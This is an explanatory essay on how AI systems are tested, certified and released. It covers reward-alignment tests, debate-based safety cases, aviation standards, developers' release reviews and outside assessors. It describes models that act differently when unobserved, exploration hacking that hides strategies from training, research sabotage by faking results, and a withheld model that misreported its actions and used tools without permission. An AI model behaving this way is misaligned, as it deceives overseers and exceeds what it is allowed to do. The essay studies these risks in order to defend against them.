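If these are the only trade-offs the warehouse offers, any rational robot that answers "yes" twice will always choose as the owner would, so the examiner doesn't need to find out *p* and *q*. In general, each pair of a best action and a worse one gives an inequality of this kind, and the examiner can discard those that follow from others. The inequalities have to be strict because a test that accepted ties would pass a robot whose penalties are both zero. Such a robot is indifferent between all routes, so it might behave perfectly or terribly.

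A robot with *q* = 7*p* passes this test even though the owner's ratio is 50. In another warehouse, where avoiding a near miss takes 20 extra minutes, the owner would take the detour and the robot wouldn't. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built test environments can cover every environment with the same states and reward function. But each test is demanding, because the examiner must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it.

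An examiner who can only ask what an agent would do in a given state cannot verify it exactly, because a policy that involves chance may choose a different action next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing these questions in simple grid worlds. The most accurate, which used states along informative routes, was nearly perfect but could still pass a misaligned agent. Tests that used the reward weights or preferences between routes made no errors.

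They also tested preferences in a driving simulator, with a simulated human whose reward function they knew. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of these needed only six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated human had answered. With real people's preferences, a pilot test was right 72% of the time, which is far from reliable enough for certification.

Trained systems may not be rational in the sense the theorem needs. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates did not predict what the actor would do at the end wall, and it isn't obvious that any one reward function explains both. Brown and colleagues consider their biggest assumption to be that the robot and the human share the same features. They say that the features can be complex and learned, and that a robot may be able to detect when its features can't explain what a person tells it. But if a robot's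 reward depends on something the examiner left out, such as whether anyone is watching, the robot can answer every question correctly and act differently afterwards.

### Debate and the return of convergence

An examiner has neither a programmable verifier nor a list of features for a question such as whether a research paper is honest. In AI debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge or a model that imitates one decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge needn't follow the whole argument, because the debaters pick one disputed step, then a disputed step within that one, until the remaining question is small enough to judge. Skilled debaters avoid claims that would be defeated under closer examination, so the single line of dispute that the judge sees is evidence about the whole argument, as one game of Go is evidence about which player is stronger.

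Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out how a developer could use this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends out a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument makes four claims:

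1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better with another policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim is about convergence, which Self-Proving models had made unnecessary. Their verifier is sound against every prover. A debate judge is protected only if the opposing debater is able and willing to expose a false argument, so the guarantee depends on how well training has gone. Buhl and colleagues are open about how little evidence they have for several steps:

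| What the argument needs | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Training has settled somewhere | Diminishing returns from more training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
| Training can find the global equilibrium in realistic time | Weak: a fast method exists for a simpler kind of game |
| Exploration hacking is the main thing that could prevent this | None; it is "mostly a hunch" |
| The agent has not engaged in exploration hacking | None yet; no known method gives a robust guarantee |
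| Small errors in judgement don't change a debate's outcome | None yet |
| Human judgements have little systematic error | Proposed trial debates, some on questions with known answers |

The evidence in the first row is another flat curve, and grokking shows how misleading that can be.

Exploration hacking means that a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Its reward would then level off below what it could achieve, which would look to developers like an ordinary plateau. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't leaving weaknesses unexploited. But in the sketch both debaters are copies of the same agent, so the opponent might also be holding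 back, which would produce the same result.

The second claim is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. The sketch relies on a protocol, unpublished at the time, in which one debater breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published it in June 2025 and proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small changes in those probabilities don't alter the conclusion. Their proof is progress on obfuscation, but the fifth row of the table remains an assumption.

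In debate experiments, judges became more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when both had much the same information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who may make mistakes when reviewing a fixed model's answer. Unlike its authors' earlier work, it does not assume an idealised verifier or independent rounds. Without independence, repeated reviews can fail together, as programs that vote on an answer do. If a false argument exploits a bias that the reviewer always has, six reviews are no more likely to catch it than one.

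The third claim allows the policy to keep changing while the agent works. Debates continue to score the agent's actions, and the developers retrain it every *k* steps, so they are certifying a training process instead of a fixed set of parameters. With a perfect reward signal, the total loss over *T* decisions would be of order ρ × *k* × √*T*, where ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, so the average loss per decision would shrink over time. As with any regret bound, the worst errors could still come at any point.

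The fourth claim therefore requires showing that sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, 50 in one run would be practically impossible. But an agent that behaves perfectly in four runs and takes 50 bad actions in the fifth has the same 1% error rate and succeeds at sabotage in a fifth of its runs. Retraining soon enough might interrupt such a burst. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error could do and acknowledge that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

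*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it prescribes how to train the agent, including continued training during deployment. The sketch doesn't extend to settings where a few errors could be catastrophic, since retraining would come too late. In those settings, developers would need evidence before deployment that the agent won't behave differently once deployed, and Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for how to get it.

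## How release decisions are made in practice

Airliners have relied on software for decades, although nobody could test a program for the billions of hours that their safety requirements imply. Regulators instead accept evidence about how the developers wrote and checked the program. AI companies have begun to borrow from aviation and other safety-critical industries, but their release decisions still depend heavily on their own judgement.

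### How aviation approves software

American and European regulators accept DO-178C, a 2011 guide from the standards body RTCA, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. The guide sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (loss of an aircraft) to level E (no effect on safety). At level A, a developer has to meet 71 objectives, none of which requires measuring a failure rate. Someone independent of the author has to check the work for 30 of them.

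Much of the required work is tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it and to tests of that code, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The developer also records which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program applies the wheel brakes if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot pulls a lever. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

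A trained network can pass such tests too easily. The warehouse robot's two-unit braking network needs only two tests, at *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.8, because the first switches both ReLUs off and the second switches both on. A network with millions of units runs the same few lines of code many more times, so a tester can exercise every line and still learn almost nothing about its behaviour.

A learned policy's behaviour depends on its parameters, none of which can be traced to a particular requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning infers complex functions from data, whereas programmers ordinarily hard-code them from requirements. They expect aviation to use it for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility.

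*WG-114*, a working group's web page at the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, gives a different reason: AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is misleading for a frozen network, which normally gives the same output for the same input. Such a network does lack a trail from each requirement to the weights that fulfil it.

SAE International's report *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out the gaps. A joint committee that SAE and EUROCAE formed in 2019 is now writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

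The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its own guidance as a concept paper in 2024 and began consulting on more formal material in November 2025. The guidance's central idea is *learning assurance*, which extends tracing to the data. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data cover them, keeps separate data for testing, and checks that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one that came out of training. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea.

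The 2024 guidance covers only models that finish learning before approval, so an airline could not let a system keep learning in flight. Reinforcement learning will take longer to fit into the new standard, even when the policy is frozen. EUROCAE plans a separate report on how reinforcement learning fits the standard and where gaps remain, with a target of June 2027.

### The parts of a safety case

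Many safety-critical industries also require a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate. It consists of a claim, the steps that lead to it, evidence for each step, and assumptions that the evidence doesn't establish.

For the warehouse robot, the claim might be that it will hit someone in at most one in a million encounters in this warehouse. The argument is that a shield stops the robot in time whenever the brakes and scanner work, and that both rarely fail. The evidence is the proof about the shield, brake measurements and the scanner's repair records. The owner assumes that the floor stays dry and nobody runs.

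Doubt about the assumptions can outweigh everything else. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure that the floor stays dry, and that on a wet floor the robot would hit someone in one encounter in 1,000. The average risk is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000, fifty times the figure in the claim. A more thorough proof for dry floors would barely change this, whereas a new drain might remove most of the risk. Writing the assumptions down shows the owner where to spend the money.

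*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide which risks are acceptable before anyone can judge the case.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, as well as before release. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

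Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, attack their own sandboxes with models from the current run, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also track how often a model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further progress. According to the article, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

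Some of these rules are easy to check. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes a rule that automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An auditor could test this by triggering an alert. The threshold for recognising tests is less reliable, because a model could stay below it by writing less about its suspicions. OpenAI partly addresses this by advising that automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't directly reward innocent-looking reasoning.

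Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家 lists the reviewers as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Letting any one reviewer veto a run is a stronger safeguard than a majority vote, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model.

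By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. The move to release is therefore the most demanding step, since sandboxes limit the harm from a misjudgement in research but protect much less once customers connect the model to their own files and accounts.

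### What lies behind a system card

Most of the main conclusions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, depend on both measurements and judgements.

| Conclusion | What Anthropic measured | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Better aligned than earlier models | Scores in thousands of simulated scenarios | Whether the scenarios resemble real use |
| At least as good at hacking as Claude Opus 5 | Scores on internal tests | Whether it could develop new kinds of attack |
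| Can't replace scarce experts on novel chemical or biological weapons | A modest difference from Claude Mythos 5.1 | Whether the weaknesses it shares with that model are disqualifying |
| Has not caused a lasting doubling of the pace of AI development | Internal measures of pace | How much of any speed-up to attribute to AI |
| Low risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Test results and monitoring | The whole argument from those results to the risk |

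Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and adds safeguards accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the previous model, explains that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has this ability. A developer that assumes the model has it can argue that the model is safe without settling that question, but needs evidence that the safeguards work.

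The conclusion about catastrophe comes from a longer document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The part on misalignment is structured as a safety case, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad models and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

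Several modest arguments can support a strong conclusion only if they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could have made its assessments of both earlier models and the current one inaccurate, in which case two of the four arguments share a weakness.

External evaluators checked less than this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two, Frontier Design and METR. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had ten business days of access for its capability tests, which used five tasks (METR, 2026). It examined whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. Its work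 therefore supports the fourth row of the table but not the last, which was left to Anthropic.

The card also reports results that got worse. In tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest. Anthropic had to decide how much the decline in refusals mattered, and it released the model. That may well have been the right decision, given the production safeguards.

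### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

A week after that release, OpenAI decided not to release its own next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

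These results were stronger evidence for withholding the model than good results could have been for releasing it. Suppose a developer permits one failure in 1,000 tasks and runs 1,000 tests. If the model fails five of them, the developer can be confident that it misses the standard, because a model that met the standard would have less than a 0.4% chance of failing five or more. But a model with twice the permitted failure rate would have a 14% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so a perfect result is weak evidence that a model meets the standard.

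A failure is also informative even when the test is unrealistic, because a model that conceals its actions in an artificial task is capable of concealing them. A model that passes by reporting its actions honestly may still conceal them in a customer's system. Withholding a model costs money and delays whatever good it would have done, but these losses are usually easier to reverse than a serious accident. OpenAI could also compare the new model with its predecessor and conclude that it was worse, without deciding how much deception is acceptable.

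OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model and release later versions. That is reasonable, but if developers repeat the same tests until a version passes, the pass is weaker evidence of correct behaviour, as it is when they choose among checkpoints. Training may also teach the model to do well on those tests, so a later version needs tests that weren't used to train or select it.

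### Outside assessors and their access

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the organisations' tasks.

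| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second study, on monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
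| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Unlike ordinary outside testers, the assessors can receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and METR can choose its own priorities within the run it studies. An examiner could use these materials to look for rewards that encouraged misconduct, which querying the finished model would not reveal directly.

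Critics compare the agreements with the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks assessors find their blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

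Control over what an evaluator publishes can matter as much as the evaluator's access to the model. METR reviewed Opus 5.5 without payment and wrote the first draft of the review, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. An unpaid evaluator has one less reason to please the developer, but still depends on it for access to the next model.

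Apollo's terms are better in this respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee that it can't establish independently, it can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal so that readers know the evidence is incomplete.

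### Legal duties and voluntary promises

So far, much of the law on frontier AI requires disclosure but lets developers choose who checks their models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but the act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies that sign its code of practice also commit to independent evaluation, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

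OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets both laws. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. Staff may use a model for weeks before anyone outside the company sees it, so part of the riskiest period is left to OpenAI's own rules.

Courts provide another check, but only after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI links its four assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls.

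Developers have also proposed common rules. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. On 30 November OpenAI proposed going further by limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold should depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a cautious developer pause without falling behind rivals.

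OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks using perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to compute, so developers could use it to compare models and agree in advance when to require stronger safeguards. But it measures only one kind of ability and doesn't show whether anyone can understand or monitor the model.

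### The case for licensed verifiers

A government could license verifiers and require developers to use them. It could choose the verifier for each model, guarantee that verifier access to the model, and forbid developers to edit the findings. Licensed verifiers could follow common methods, so that customers could compare their results and developers could not shop around for a lenient verifier.

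There is good evidence from another field that such changes improve audits. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were typically higher. In the experiment, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

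This may be hard to copy for AI because it relies on repeated measurements. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but nobody can yet measure whether a model will deceive its users next year. If every available test misses a condition that makes the model misbehave, a licensed verifier will miss it too, and the licence may make customers less careful.

In a cautionary case from medical devices, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years and hid the silicone during announced inspections. TÜV Rheinland, a German company with official authority to approve medical devices, had certified PIP's quality system. The certificate covered PIP's procedures, but patients and surgeons could easily take it as a judgement on the implants.

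Licensing is therefore more promising for facts that a second inspector could check. A verifier could confirm that a developer ran the tests it describes, reported every failed attempt, and stopped a run when a manager vetoed it. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a certificate would be useful as long as nobody presented it as proof that the model is safe.

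### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate applies to the system the examiner saw, under the conditions the examiner assumed, and either can change soon after release. Fine-tuning can alter every parameter, and new users bring new requests. A new tool changes what the policy's actions can do without changing the policy itself. Suppose the warehouse robot starts pulling a trailer that halves its braking force. At 2 metres per second it now needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1, so the shield will let it drive too close to people, even though neither the policy nor the shield has changed.

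Full reassessment is the safest response, but for learned policies it can mean repeating every test, and it is slow compared with how often developers release models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 sixty days after Opus 5. At that pace, an assessment that took four months, as Apollo's did, would finish about when the second successor came out.

Under American law, a medical device manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, the maker of a program that reads X-rays could retrain it on images from a new scanner.

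The warehouse owner could agree a similar plan with the robot's developer. It might allow monthly retraining on new recordings, provided that the shield stays the same and each version passes a test. The test has to become stricter over time because each update, like each extra checkpoint, is another chance for an unacceptable policy to pass by luck. To keep the total error probability below 5% however many updates follow, the plan can allow update number *k* an error of

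5% / (*k* × (*k* + 1)).

These amounts add up to less than 5% because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so the middle terms cancel. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 then takes about 3,700 trials without a failure for the first update and about 8,000 for the twelfth. The tester also has to draw new trials for each version.

A plan should compare each version with the one that the examiner originally approved. If each update may have a failure rate 10% higher than the last, the twelfth can have more than three times the original rate without breaking the rule. A plan also can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, so it suits an X-ray program better than a general assistant whose customers keep connecting it to new software.

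Continued learning is the hardest case because there may be no separate versions to test. The developer can turn it into a series of updates by freezing the policy while the robot collects experience for a month, then training and testing a copy. The robot adapts somewhat more slowly, but the owner always knows which policy it is running.

Monitoring a model in use can find problems that nobody anticipated. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model it had trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. This went well because the company could withdraw the model from a small group of users. Monitoring would come too late where the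 first failure could be catastrophic.

Developers of frontier models already combine scheduled reviews with reviews after changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It also has to revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. OpenAI can apply the second rule only if it notices the increased risk, and a customer who connects the model to a new system may know about the change first.
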